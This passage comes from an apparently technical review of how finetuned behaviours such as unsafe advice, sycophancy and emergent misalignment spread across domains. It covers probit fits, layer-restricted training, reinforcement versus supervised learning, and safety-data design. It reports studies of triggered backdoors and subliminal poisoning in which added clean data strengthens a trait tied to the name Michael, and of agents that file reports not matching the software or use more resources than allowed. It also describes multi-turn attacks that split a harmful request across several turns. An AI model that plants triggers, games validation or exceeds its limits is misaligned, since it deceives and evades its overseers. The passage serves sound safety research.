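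| Rate in trained domain | Probit | Predicted probit in new domain | Predicted rate in new domain | New rate ÷ trained rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.64 | −1.99 | 2% | 0.47 |
| 20% | −0.84 | −1.50 | 7% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.00 | 16% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.84 | −0.50 | 31% | 0.39 |
| 95% | 1.64 | −0.01 | 49% | 0.52 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 0.23 | 59% | 0.60 |

The relation between the rates in the two domains is fixed on the probit scale, but their ratio varies. Raising the rate in the trained domain from 20% to 50% adds about 9 percentage points in the new domain, and raising it from 95% to 98% adds about 10. The model moves along the same probit line in both cases, but someone who looked only at raw rates could conclude that the last stage of training made the behavior spread in a new way.

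### What moves a model along its line

A single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9) for each of the ten domain pairs with unsafe advice and each of the four with sycophancy learned from legal advice. Lines fitted to each model separately had a median R² of 0.93 for unsafe advice and 0.97 for sycophancy.

Changing the learning rate, training duration, weight decay or amount of data mostly moved models along these lines. In Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical advice, the slope for any test domain varied by at most 0.13 across weight-decay settings, and by at most 0.13 between ordinary finetuning and LoRA, which restricts parameter changes to a simple form. These choices can reduce spread, but mainly by making the model learn the behavior less well in its trained domain.

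There is less evidence on the amount of data than on the learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the number of examples only from 2,048 to 6,144 and the number of passes from one to three, in one model. Since a few hundred examples of bad advice can produce nearly the full effect, the model may have learned most of what it could from the data even with their smallest dataset.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules, and none kept a model much better aligned at the same training loss. This also suggests that models can't move far from the line. The largest advantage was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale with 24 questions, but between 1.5 and 4.1 points with 200 or more, so most of the apparent advantage probably came from the small sample. All these runs used the same model and data.

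### Predicting a model the line hasn't seen

A line is more useful if developers can fit it on some models and apply it to others. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the line to the other four, and using the left-out model's rate in the trained domain to predict its rate elsewhere. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. R² was negative in 7 of the 50 tests with unsafe advice, meaning the predictions were worse than using the left-out model's own average.

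The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviors. That would be small enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 50%, but too large to confirm that a rate is below 5%. The high R² values partly reflect the wide range of learning rates, because a line explains more of the variation when the points are spread further apart.

OLMo-3-7B was the clearest exception. When models learned unsafe advice from extreme sports and were tested on medicine, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. When the same training was tested on cooking, the prediction for OLMo had an R² of −6.81 and a typical error of 14 points. OLMo's rates on cooking varied little, which makes R² much lower for a given error, but an error of 14 points is large in any case.

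The scoring method changed the rates far more than the slopes. Under the researchers' own instructions, the judge classed 25.4% of about 547,000 responses as unsafe. Under the stricter scoring method from the original research on emergent misalignment, only 4.3% of the same responses were classed as unsafe. Both methods gave roughly straight lines with similar slopes, so a developer could use either to study how spread changes with training, but shouldn't apply a line from one to rates from the other.

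Small features of the data could also shift a fitted line. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an apparent pattern in whether models could be repeatedly misaligned and realigned. The pattern depended largely on the lengths of the training responses, and it changed when the researchers evened out those lengths while preserving the meaning. Mukherjee and colleagues took their unsafe training data from one earlier project, so a line fitted to it may not hold for unsafe advice written in a different style.

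### Misalignment that appears late

Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late in training on insecure code, which seems to conflict with a fixed relation between domains. On average, it became detectable only after models had learned 93% of the coding task. With reckless medical advice, it became detectable at about 39%, and stopping early enough to avoid it always meant losing more than a tenth of what the model would have learned.

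A line can fit both patterns if its height depends on the pair of domains. Reckless medical advice is close to test questions about harm and safety, so its line should be higher and misalignment should show up sooner. Insecure code is further from those questions. On a line with an intercept of −3 and a slope of 0.8, a rate of 50% in the trained domain gives 0.1% in the new domain, 93% gives 3%, and 99.9% gives 30%. Misalignment would then seem to appear suddenly, after the model had almost finished learning the task.

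Not every result fits this explanation easily. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had already reached 100% of its final coding performance at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. The line can explain the later misalignment only if the coding test was too coarse to detect further learning. Schreiber and Goldstein also cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which preserved 97.7% of its task performance but removed 76.5% of the misalignment. On the invented medical line, lowering the trained rate from 98% to 95% would reduce the rate in the new domain by only about a sixth. The comparison is rough because Schreiber and Goldstein's scores aren't expression rates. Still, gentler training may help more in very large models than in the 7- to 14-billion-parameter models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested.

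Much longer training may also change the relation. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a training penalty on selected features inside a model. The penalty prevented emergent misalignment during one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with further passes. Lines fitted to one to three passes may therefore poorly predict the effects of many more.

### Why a line fits several views

A line is what we'd expect if one quantity controls the behavior in every domain. Let $s$ be the strength of training, and suppose each domain responds to it at its own rate:

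$$z_{\text{trained}} = a_1 + b_1 s \qquad z_{\text{new}} = a_2 + b_2 s$$

Here $z$ is the probit of the expression rate. Solving the left equation for $s$ and substituting it into the right one gives

$$z_{\text{new}} = \left(a_2 - \frac{b_2}{b_1} a_1\right) + \frac{b_2}{b_1}\, z_{\text{trained}}$$

The strength $s$ has dropped out. It determines where a model lies on the line, while the pair of domains determines the line itself.

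On the total-exposure view, $s$ would be the amount of training, with a separate curve for each domain. On the shared-trait view, $s$ would be how strongly the model has adopted the trait. The fit doesn't favor either view. The simplest nearest-context formula is harder to reconcile with the fit, because it contains only distance and so predicts that stronger training changes nothing. It needs another term for the strength of the behavior in the closest context.

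The weighted sum's prediction depends on the shape of $g$. With $n$ examples in one trained domain, the sum is $n$ in that domain and $n e^{-d/h}$ in a domain at distance $d$. If the probit rises in proportion to the logarithm of the sum, distance lowers the line relating the two domains' probits but leaves its slope at 1. If the probit rises in proportion to the sum itself, the slope is $e^{-d/h}$, which falls with distance. Slopes well below 1 for unsafe advice are evidence against the logarithmic version, unless each domain has its own curve.

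The lines for sycophancy were close to $y = x$, so a model that was sycophantic in 70% of its answers about law would be sycophantic in roughly 70% of its answers about finance. Distance between topics can't explain why unsafe advice usually weakened as it spread when sycophancy didn't, or why the slope for unsafe advice depended on direction. In OLMo, that slope was 0.82 from medicine to extreme sports and 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, although the distance is the same both ways.

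Similar prompt formats might explain part of the sycophancy result. In the researchers' sample prompts, the user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief, whether the subject is law or blood sugar. If the test prompts have the same format, they resemble the training data in a way that topic labels don't capture. Agreeing also takes little knowledge of the subject, whereas unsafe advice has to involve a hazard that fits the question. Testing sycophancy on prompts with a different format would help separate these explanations.

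Each model was trained on a single domain, so the lines don't show how the effects of different domains combine. Suppose training on medicine alone gives a 20% rate of unsafe cooking advice, and training on extreme sports alone gives 30%. Training on both might give 30% if only the more effective domain matters, or considerably more if the effects add up.

### Training only some of the layers

Mukherjee and colleagues did change the slope by choosing which layers to train. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and Qwen2.5-14B has 48. When the researchers updated only three consecutive layers, unsafe advice spread less if those layers came late in the sequence. For medicine and DIY, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave a lower slope for all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50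 comparisons within individual models.

Training only the early layers sometimes made the slope steeper than training the whole model did. In OLMo, the slope from medicine to extreme sports was 1.15 after training only the first three layers, 0.82 with all layers and 0.69 with only the last three. In Qwen2.5-7B, the slope from medicine to cybersecurity was about 0.77 whether training covered the first three layers or all of them, and 0.60 with only the last three.

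Two lines with the same intercept cross where the trained rate is 50%. The line with the lower slope predicts more spread below that point and less above it. With an intercept of −1 and a trained rate of 20%, the predicted rate in the new context is 6% with a slope of 0.63 and 9% with a slope of 0.37. At a trained rate of 95%, the predictions are 51% and 35%.

The researchers checked the actual rates by matching runs of the same model whose rates in the trained domain differed by at most two percentage points. The table compares late-layer with early-layer training in the untrained domains.

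| Matched runs | Comparisons | Median difference with late layers | Share with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,450 | −2 points | 63% |
| Trained rate at least 50% in both runs | 376 | −28 points | 94% |

Late-layer training therefore limits spread mainly when the model has learned the behavior well. Most of these comparisons come from Qwen2.5-14B, and many share a training run, so they aren't independent. Training early or late layers also made little difference for sycophancy, which followed almost the same line in both cases.

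The reason for the effect is unclear. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and scored its answers against reference answers, so the effect doesn't require unsafe content or a language-model judge. But when they added an "unsafe" direction to the model's activations instead of training the model, the direction had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where a behavior is easiest to bring out apparently don't determine how far training spreads it.

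The result does show that a formula based only on the training data is incomplete. Whether early or late layers are updated changes the spread, even when the number of examples and the distance between texts stay the same. A distance based on gradients could account for this, because it depends on which parameters can change. Two prompts might have similar gradients in the early layers and quite different ones in the late layers. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't measure this, so the explanation remains a guess.

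### Reinforcement learning and supervised finetuning

The method of training can matter as much as its strength. Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised finetuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared this method with reinforcement learning in *The Generalization Spectrum*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 64 programming problems and tested it on problems at five distances from the training problems.

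The closest test used the same problems as training, also with solutions in Python. The next required solutions in C++ instead. A third set kept the underlying task but changed the story completely; for example, a maze with lava became a railway with closed tracks. A fourth contained different problems from the same broad category of algorithm, and the last contained unrelated programming problems.

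Stronger training usually improves both memory of the training problems and performance on new ones. The researchers therefore compared models at points in training where each model solved about the same share of the training problems. The table gives the percentage solved at each distance.

| Training | Same problem | In C++ | New story | Same category | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
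| Supervised | 42 | 41 | 29 | 19 | 19 |
| Supervised | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| Supervised | 69 | 44 | 29 | 18 | 20 |
| Reinforcement | 41 | 34 | 32 | 24 | 29 |
| Reinforcement | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| Reinforcement | 71 | 63 | 43 | 32 | 34 |
| Reinforcement | 80 | 72 | 49 | 34 | 37 |

When supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning had each raised performance on the original problems by about 35 points, their effects elsewhere differed. Supervised finetuning had raised performance by 17 points in C++ and 2 points on problems with a new story, lowered it by 5 points on problems from the same category, and left it almost unchanged on unrelated problems. Reinforcement learning had raised it by 30 points in C++, 10 on problems with a new story, 9 on problems from the same category, and 13 on unrelated problems. Its gains shrank more slowly as problems became less similar to the originals,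 and the larger gain on unrelated problems suggests some general improvement at programming.

Stronger training carried the skill further with reinforcement learning, but further supervised training had almost no effect beyond the training problems. As the share of training problems solved rose from 42% to 69% with supervised training, performance changed by no more than 3 points at any other distance from those problems. With reinforcement learning, as that share rose from 41% to 80%, performance improved by 38 points in C++, 17 on new stories and 8 to 10 on the two more distant sets.

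This differs from the linear trends that Mukherjee and colleagues found, where stronger supervised finetuning also raised the rate in other domains. Repetition may be one reason for the difference. Each batch in the programming experiment had 64 problems, as many as the whole training set, so the supervised model that solved 69% of them had gone through the set about 1,900 times. Mukherjee and colleagues trained on thousands of examples for at most three passes.

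The source of the training answers also mattered. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used supervised finetuning on correct solutions the model had written itself, the model solved 60% of the original problems, 29% of those in the same category and 31% of unrelated ones. These results were much closer to those from reinforcement learning than to those from training on reference solutions. On C++ problems, however, the model solved 40%, no better than with ordinary supervised finetuning.

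Part of the gap came from C++ programs that failed to compile. On average, 17.6% failed after training on reference solutions, compared with 6.8% after training on the model's own solutions and 5.5% after reinforcement learning. Training on someone else's Python may have interfered with the model's knowledge of C++.

Faster learning didn't help the skill transfer to new problems either. When reinforcement learning included hints about the algorithm, models solved about 60% of the original problems after 60 or 70 training steps instead of 170. But they solved only 22% to 23% of other problems in the same category, compared with 33% without hints. The hints may have made what the models learned more specific to the original problems, though these models had also trained for fewer steps.

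Reinforcement learning's advantage is less certain on problems far from the training set than on those close to it. With 256 training problems instead of 64, it still did better than supervised finetuning on C++ and new stories, but the two methods performed similarly on the two most distant sets. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that solved about half of the original problems, reinforcement learning led supervised finetuning by 7 points in C++ and on problems from the same category, 5 on new stories, and 2 on unrelated problems.

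These results may not carry over to behaviors such as flattery. To solve a new programming problem, a model has to find a correct algorithm and implement it, which it may be unable to do. Flattering a user in a new context requires almost no new ability, so a behavior could spread much further than a skill after the same training. Reinforcement learning can spread harmful behavior, as it did when researchers rewarded o3-mini for incorrect answers, but that experiment didn't compare it with supervised finetuning in models that expressed the trained behavior equally often. A direct test would train models to flatter with each method, select ones that do so equally often in the training context, and measure how often they flatter in progressively more distant contexts.

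## Does data without the behavior change where it spreads?

Exposure counts only the training examples that show a behavior, but the rest of the data can also affect where the behavior appears, as harmless chat did in the mixtures that Dubiński and colleagues tested. The most important of this other data is *contrast data*, which consists of examples that resemble those showing the behavior but don't show it. Contrast data usually narrows the contexts where the behavior appears, but in some cases a model barely learns the behavior without it.

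### A trait that appears only after dilution

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) finetuned the open model Qwen3-8B on mixtures of poisoned and clean examples. The poisoned examples came from a source associated with some trait, and their prompts all contained a trigger, usually the user name Michael. The clean examples were similar tasks without the trigger or the trait.

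In the main experiment, the researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The original Qwen3-8B, without the German instruction, wrote the lists for users with other names or no name. The copy's responses contained only numbers, so there was no German in the training data. A model can still pick up a trait from such data if it started out identical to the model that wrote the data, an effect called subliminal learning. The researchers then asked the models finetuned on this data for responses such as a short story or a fun fact.

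Models trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, the models answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never did so for anyone else. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the same number of updates on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. More exposure didn't have the same effect either, since the rate never exceeded 4.0% with 100,000 poisoned lists.

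Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with other traits and triggers.

| Trait | Trigger | Poisoned data only | With clean data | With clean data, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% | 6.1% or less |
| Misaligned answers | An instruction to pass a grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
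| Reads other digits as 7 | A white patch on the image | 9.8% | 60.5% | 0.3% or less |

The persona result comes from training on the old bird names that had given GPT-4.1 a 19th-century character. In Qwen3-8B, 600 examples had little effect until the researchers added 20,000 that used current bird names. But the language-model judge was lenient. A person checked 220 responses from a Gemma model, all of which the judge had counted as showing the persona, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Most of the others contained scattered archaic fragments, which also appeared only for Michael.

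The misalignment result is smaller but more surprising, because the models that saw fewer poisoned examples became more misaligned. The poisoned examples were answers that gamed a scoring rule, paired with a system prompt that asked the model to game the rule, as in inoculation prompting. Models trained on 970 poisoned examples reached 6.7% misalignment, while models trained on 194 poisoned examples and 776 others reached 15.7%. The untrained model scored 4.3%. The figures for both mixtures are slightly inflated because they come from each run's most misaligned point in training.

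The last row comes from a small image classifier. The researchers labeled 500 patched images of the digits 0 to 4 as 7, then tested the classifier on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the error rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on language or anything like a character.

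### Crediting the task or the trigger

Every poisoned list contains both the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael, so the trait could go with either. Clarke and colleagues model this ambiguity with *ridge regression*, a method of fitting data that penalizes large coefficients. Set the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples to 1. The learner credits an amount $t$ to the task and $g$ to the trigger, choosing them to minimize

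$$n_p(1 - t - g)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

The first term is the error on the $n_p$ poisoned examples. The $n_c$ clean examples contain the task without the trait, so any credit given to the task causes errors on them. The number $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task.

The constants $a$ and $c$ come from the penalty, which keeps the finetuned model close to the original. The task takes up most of the prompt and the whole response, while the trigger is one name. Attaching the trait to the task therefore takes a smaller change to the model, so $a$ is much smaller than $c$. The researchers use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration.

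At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives

$$n_p(1 - t - g) = (a + q\,n_c)\,t = c\,g$$

and solving for $g$ gives

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

When Michael asks for a short story, the prompt contains the trigger but not the task, so the trait appears with strength $g$. The next table gives $g$ for several training sets with $q = 1$.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Credit to task | Credit to trigger |
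|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Without clean data, the task gets $c/a = 30$ times as much credit as the trigger, however many poisoned examples there are, so 20 times more poisoned data hardly helps. With 100,000 clean examples, the trigger gets about 67 times as much credit as the task. The numbers in the table are strengths, and the formula doesn't convert them into expression rates.

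A similar effect occurs in conditioning. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, an animal that has strongly associated one cue with an outcome learns little about a second cue that always appears with the first. Presenting the first cue without the outcome weakens that association and lets the animal form a stronger association between the second cue and the outcome.

Measurements inside two of the finetuned models also fit the explanation. The researchers found the direction in which the original model's activations move when it is told to answer in German. In the model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, activations had moved slightly in this direction for every name, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for others. In the model trained on the mixture, they had moved 600 units for Michael, while the changes for other names were almost at right angles to the German direction. So the poisoned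 lists had taught the first model something, but too weakly to show in its answers.

### What this means for the formulas

When the researchers added clean lists, the number of poisoned examples and the distance from Michael's questions to the closest one stayed the same, but the rate of German answers rose from 0% to 72%. Therefore, neither total exposure nor the closest trained example can fully explain the spread. The weighted sum can't either, because it includes only examples that carry the behavior.

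Counting clean examples against the behavior makes the prediction worse. In Nosofsky's ratio, which could explain why harmless chat suppressed misalignment, clean examples only increase the denominator, so they should make German answers rarer. The ratio could still fit the results if distances change during training. Once training includes clean lists, the name separates the two kinds of data and could count for more in the distance, much as selective attention gives some features more weight in Nosofsky's account of human judgment. But the distance between two prompts would then depend on the whole training set, so researchers couldn't calculate it from the prompts alone.

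The bird names offer some support for the shared-trait view. Clean examples worked best when they gave the modern names of the same birds. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B showed the persona 60.1% of the time with these examples and 39.8% of the time when the clean examples used other names from the same 19th-century book that are still in use. When Michael's answers differ from everyone else's mainly in their era, it is easier to infer that he is a 19th-century speaker. The regression takes the trait as given, so it doesn't explain how old bird names come to suggest a century.

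### How much data it takes, and of what kind

Unrelated clean data is a poor substitute for closely matched clean data. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers lowered the rate to 0%. Replacing half of them lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% when the original model had written the answers, and to 10.4% when the answers came with the instructions. Misalignment depended less on a close match. General instruction data raised its rate to 9.7%, compared with 15.7% for closely matched data, but mathematics problems left it at 6.0%, no higher than with no clean data.

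Unrelated data can also fail to suppress a behavior. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing ordinary chat into harmful financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly. Misalignment depended much more on which harmful dataset was used.

Models also need a minimum number of poisoned examples to learn the trait. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B didn't learn it from 400 poisoned lists, but it answered Michael in German 18% of the time after 500 and 70% after 1,500. The threshold seems to depend on how often a batch contains a poisoned example. With 500 poisoned lists, models never learned the trait when batches held 64 examples or fewer, even though smaller batches gave them more updates. So too much clean data can dilute a small amount of poison after all. The regression doesn't predict this because it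 has no batches.

Souly and colleagues found that the backdoors they studied needed about the same number of poisoned examples regardless of the amount of clean data. The poisoned examples showed the behavior openly next to the trigger, which probably left less ambiguity for contrast data to resolve.

Contrast data isn't always necessary for subliminal learning either. Gemma-3-4b began answering Michael in German after about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones, and did so every time after 200,000. The regression can't explain this. GPT-4.1 also picked up a persona from bird names without contrast data, so larger models may depend less on such data. Clarke and colleagues tested only language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly with LoRA and one artificial trigger.

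### Triggers learned without contrast data

If finetuning data contains only harmful examples, nothing in it separates a trigger from the rest of the prompt. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a behavior can become tied to a trigger anyway. He finetuned three open models only on harmful advice. Every example included the trigger, an instruction to respond inside start and end tags. He then asked the models the eight standard questions with and without the trigger. Each cell gives the misalignment rate without the trigger, then with it.

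| Training data | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.0%, 22.8% | 0.2%, 13.0% | 1.0%, 12.2% |
| Finance | 16.25%, 40.0% | 13.75%, 21.25% | 6.25%, 32.5% |
| Extreme sports | 2.5%, 25.0% | 1.25%, 8.75% | 2.5%, 26.25% |

Misalignment became tied to the trigger, almost completely in medicine but only partly in finance. Saxena calls this *semantic containment* because reworded triggers also produced misalignment. A model trained with an instruction to begin its response with "it looks like a duck" was misaligned 17.5% of the time when given that instruction and 23.8% of the time when the phrase was changed to "it quacks like a duck".

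His conclusion that mixing in harmless data plays no role in creating the boundary is stronger than his finance results support. With 20% harmless examples in the finance data, misalignment without the trigger fell to 2.5% in Qwen and 0% in Gemma. The finance and sports figures are also less precise than the medical ones. They are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 responses per condition, not the 400 the paper describes.

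The models may also have had contrast data from earlier training. All three were already chat assistants, so they had been trained on many harmless responses to prompts without the tags. If finetuning changes the models little enough, that earlier training could keep their behavior harmless wherever the trigger is absent.

An experiment by Clarke and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and no clean data. At the same low learning rate Saxena used, the models were misaligned 53.4% of the time with the instruction and 11.3% without it. In a setup with a learning rate 80 times as high, training with the instruction no longer contained the misalignment.

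The trigger can be unrelated to the behavior. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) trained models with fixed system prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In most of their seven setups, training with an irrelevant prompt made at least one trained trait weaker when the prompt was absent. But in a setup that taught Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread further. They ran each condition only once, so some of these differences may be noise. Rewording the inoculation prompts thousands of ways usually made the traits less dependent on them, as we would expect if models learn to associate traits with whatever stays constant.

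### Accidental triggers in ordinary training data

Developers create such patterns unintentionally because they assemble finetuning data from separate datasets, each built to teach one thing. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes failures that arise when a model links a behavior to an incidental feature of the dataset that taught it.

The search for these failures was automated. One language model wrote prompts with randomly combined features, a second scored the responses for a given kind of failure, and the search then favored the features of the prompts that produced the worst failures. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 turned a few sentences about what to do in different weather into a Python program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary programming task that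 mentioned invoices and vouchers.

The search looks for the worst cases, so it doesn't measure how often users meet them. Many of the failures did recur after the researchers reworded the prompts, generally in tens of percent of responses. But small changes to a prompt could still matter a great deal. Haiku rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts and "Is (2+5)=7?" in none.

The training data for those models is secret, so Murray and colleagues traced causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose data the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published. They had a language model describe ten features of every training prompt and ten of every response. For each failure, they found the 1,000 training responses most like the faulty one and counted which features their prompts shared. They took the most common feature that also appeared in the failing prompt as the likely trigger.

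Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. The model also said that Ai2 had made other companies' models, though only 220 of its 940,000 training prompts were about its own identity. The data had few examples that would have corrected either behavior, such as elaborately worded requests that need no code or questions about who made other models.

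One of these links could lower test scores. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. Most responses in that dataset called a Python tool that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to test questions without changing their meaning, the model used the tool 50% more often, made up the tool's output and got more answers wrong.

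The researchers also retrained the model to test whether these correlations were causal. In about 250 training examples, the answer rejects a false claim about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims too, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It did this less often when the researchers removed some of the 250 examples. Adding correctly answered questions about true claims (contrast data) also reduced these errors, without changing the number of examples that taught rejection. The retrained models still rejected over 90% of false claims.

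### The prompts attached to contrast data

The effect of contrast data also depends on which prompts accompany it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models on responses, most of which showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as writing in French and in capital letters. The 5% that were clean showed only the wanted trait. They used inoculation prompts, which request the unwanted trait, only on the responses that showed both. They gave the clean responses a variety of prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait, and repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of training.

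In all six of their setups, the unwanted trait then appeared less often on prompts that didn't ask for it than after ordinary inoculation. Repetition accounts for only part of the improvement, because models trained on the same examples with the same repetitions, but with the request on every prompt, did worse on average. Both groups of models had the same exposure to both traits, and only the prompts on the clean examples differed.

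Mistakes in sorting the data had unequal effects. The unwanted trait spread considerably more when the researchers put responses showing it among the supposedly clean ones. When they instead put clean responses in place of up to half of the mixed ones that followed the request, spread changed little, but the request triggered the trait less often, roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

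## What the evidence means for building, filtering and testing safety data

Developers who build safety data must decide which contexts to cover, how many examples to include in each, and how much the examples should vary. The four views lead to different choices, which are easiest to compare when the total number of examples is fixed.

### Dividing 1,000 examples among ten contexts

Suppose a developer can collect at most 1,000 examples and will deploy a model in ten contexts that fall into three groups: six chat topics, three kinds of tool use, and one language that is rare in the pretraining data. The distance between two contexts is 1 if they are in the same group and 4 if they are not.

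On the nearest-context view, the developer should put some examples in all ten contexts, which reduces every distance to zero. The exact split doesn't matter as long as the model learns the behavior in each one. If the developer could cover only three contexts, choosing one from each group would leave every other context within distance 1.

On the total-exposure view, an example is equally useful wherever it comes from, so the developer should buy the cheapest examples, probably English chats, and spend any savings on more of them.

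Under the weighted-sum view with $h = 1$, an example has a weight of 1 in its own context, $e^{-1} = 0.37$ in other contexts in its group, and $e^{-4} = 0.018$ in contexts in other groups. The table gives the weighted sum in each kind of context.

| Allocation | Chat topics | Tool contexts | Rare language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 in one chat topic | 1,000 there, 368 in the others | 18 | 18 |
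| 100 in each context | 291 | 186 | 116 |
| 73 per chat topic, 119 per tool context, 205 in the rare language | 218 | 218 | 220 |

An equal split favors the chat topics, because each one benefits from the other five. To equalize the sums, the developer has to give the isolated language almost three times as many examples as each chat topic. The examples within a context should also differ from one another, because near-duplicates together add less than the sum of their individual weights.

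On the shared-trait view, the developer should vary everything except the intended rule. Suppose the rule is to refuse requests that would cause serious harm. In each context, the developer could write 50 harmful requests with refusals and 50 similar but harmless requests with helpful answers. The wording, length and system prompts should vary in the same way in both sets, so that harm is the only consistent difference between them. If the tool examples were all refusals and the chat examples were all helpful answers, the model could instead learn to refuse whenever it has tools.

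This design leaves only 500 examples of refusal. That may be enough, because about 300 examples of bad career advice had as much effect as 5,900. But a rule with exceptions may take more examples to learn than a bad habit.

A developer who doesn't know which view is right should start with an equal split and paired examples. With an equal split, even the worst-covered context gets more than half the weighted sum it would get under the balanced allocation. Putting every example in one chat topic gives the tool contexts less than a tenth of what they would get under the balanced allocation, and makes sense only if total exposure is all that matters. A developer could later shift examples toward isolated contexts, but that requires knowing the distances and $h$, and the values used here are invented.

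### Safety training on new tasks and tools

How many examples a context needs depends on how much safe behavior carries over from other contexts. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) measured this for agents that could earn more reward by breaking a stated rule. In "Validation" tasks, the agent repairs software and publishes evidence that the repair works, but it can raise its score with reports that don't match the current software. In "Allocation" tasks, it can get more done by using more resources than it is allowed.

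Shen used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on Validation tasks. One copy received only the task reward, while the other also lost a fixed amount of reward whenever it broke a rule. The penalized copy broke no rules in 48 restricted attempts at Validation. On 32 new Allocation tasks, it committed profitable violations (ones that earned more than any permitted strategy could) in 27.4% of attempts, compared with 45.2% for the unpenalized copy. It also did more useful work when the limits were relaxed, so it hadn't simply become inactive.

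The penalty therefore eliminated observed violations in the trained task type and about two fifths of the profitable ones in a new type. The second figure is imprecise because each copy made only 62 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 95% interval for the 18-point gap would run from about 1 to 34 points. Training on reward alone may also have made violations on Allocation more common than in the original model. If so, part of the gap comes from preventing that increase, and the gap overstates how much the penalty improved on the original model.

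Safe behavior transferred further in another of Shen's experiments, where the agent trained on Allocation and on a task with a limited number of calls to an outside service. The test tasks involved releasing a product under evidence and approval rules that changed partway through. The penalty raised the share of tasks that the agent completed without a violation from 53.1% to 89.1%. When the test tasks also involved changing permissions, the gain was only 10.9 percentage points. Shen then rewrote the changing-evidence tasks as warehouse, finance, manufacturing and public-service work, keeping the underlying rules the same. The gains ranged from 12.5 to 50 points, so a result from a single setting could be very misleading.

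In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) found almost complete transfer between tools when they trained a defense against attacks that split a harmful request across several turns. For example, a user asks for a function that returns a delete command, then for one that returns the location to delete, and finally asks the agent to run the two together. The researchers left the agent's language model unchanged and trained a separate encoder, which summarizes the interaction so far and passes the summary to the model before each action. When the encoder was trained on data from one tool domain, attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time, and less than 7% of the time in eight other domains.

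The encoder had an easier task than Shen's agents. Its training targets were the same model's safe responses to the harmful task when it was stated openly, so the encoder had to bring out a response the model could already give, whereas Shen's agents had to learn to forgo reward. The attacks also had the same structure in every domain. Switching tools may be only a small change from the training context when the model already recognizes the harm and nothing else differs.

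### Safety training across languages

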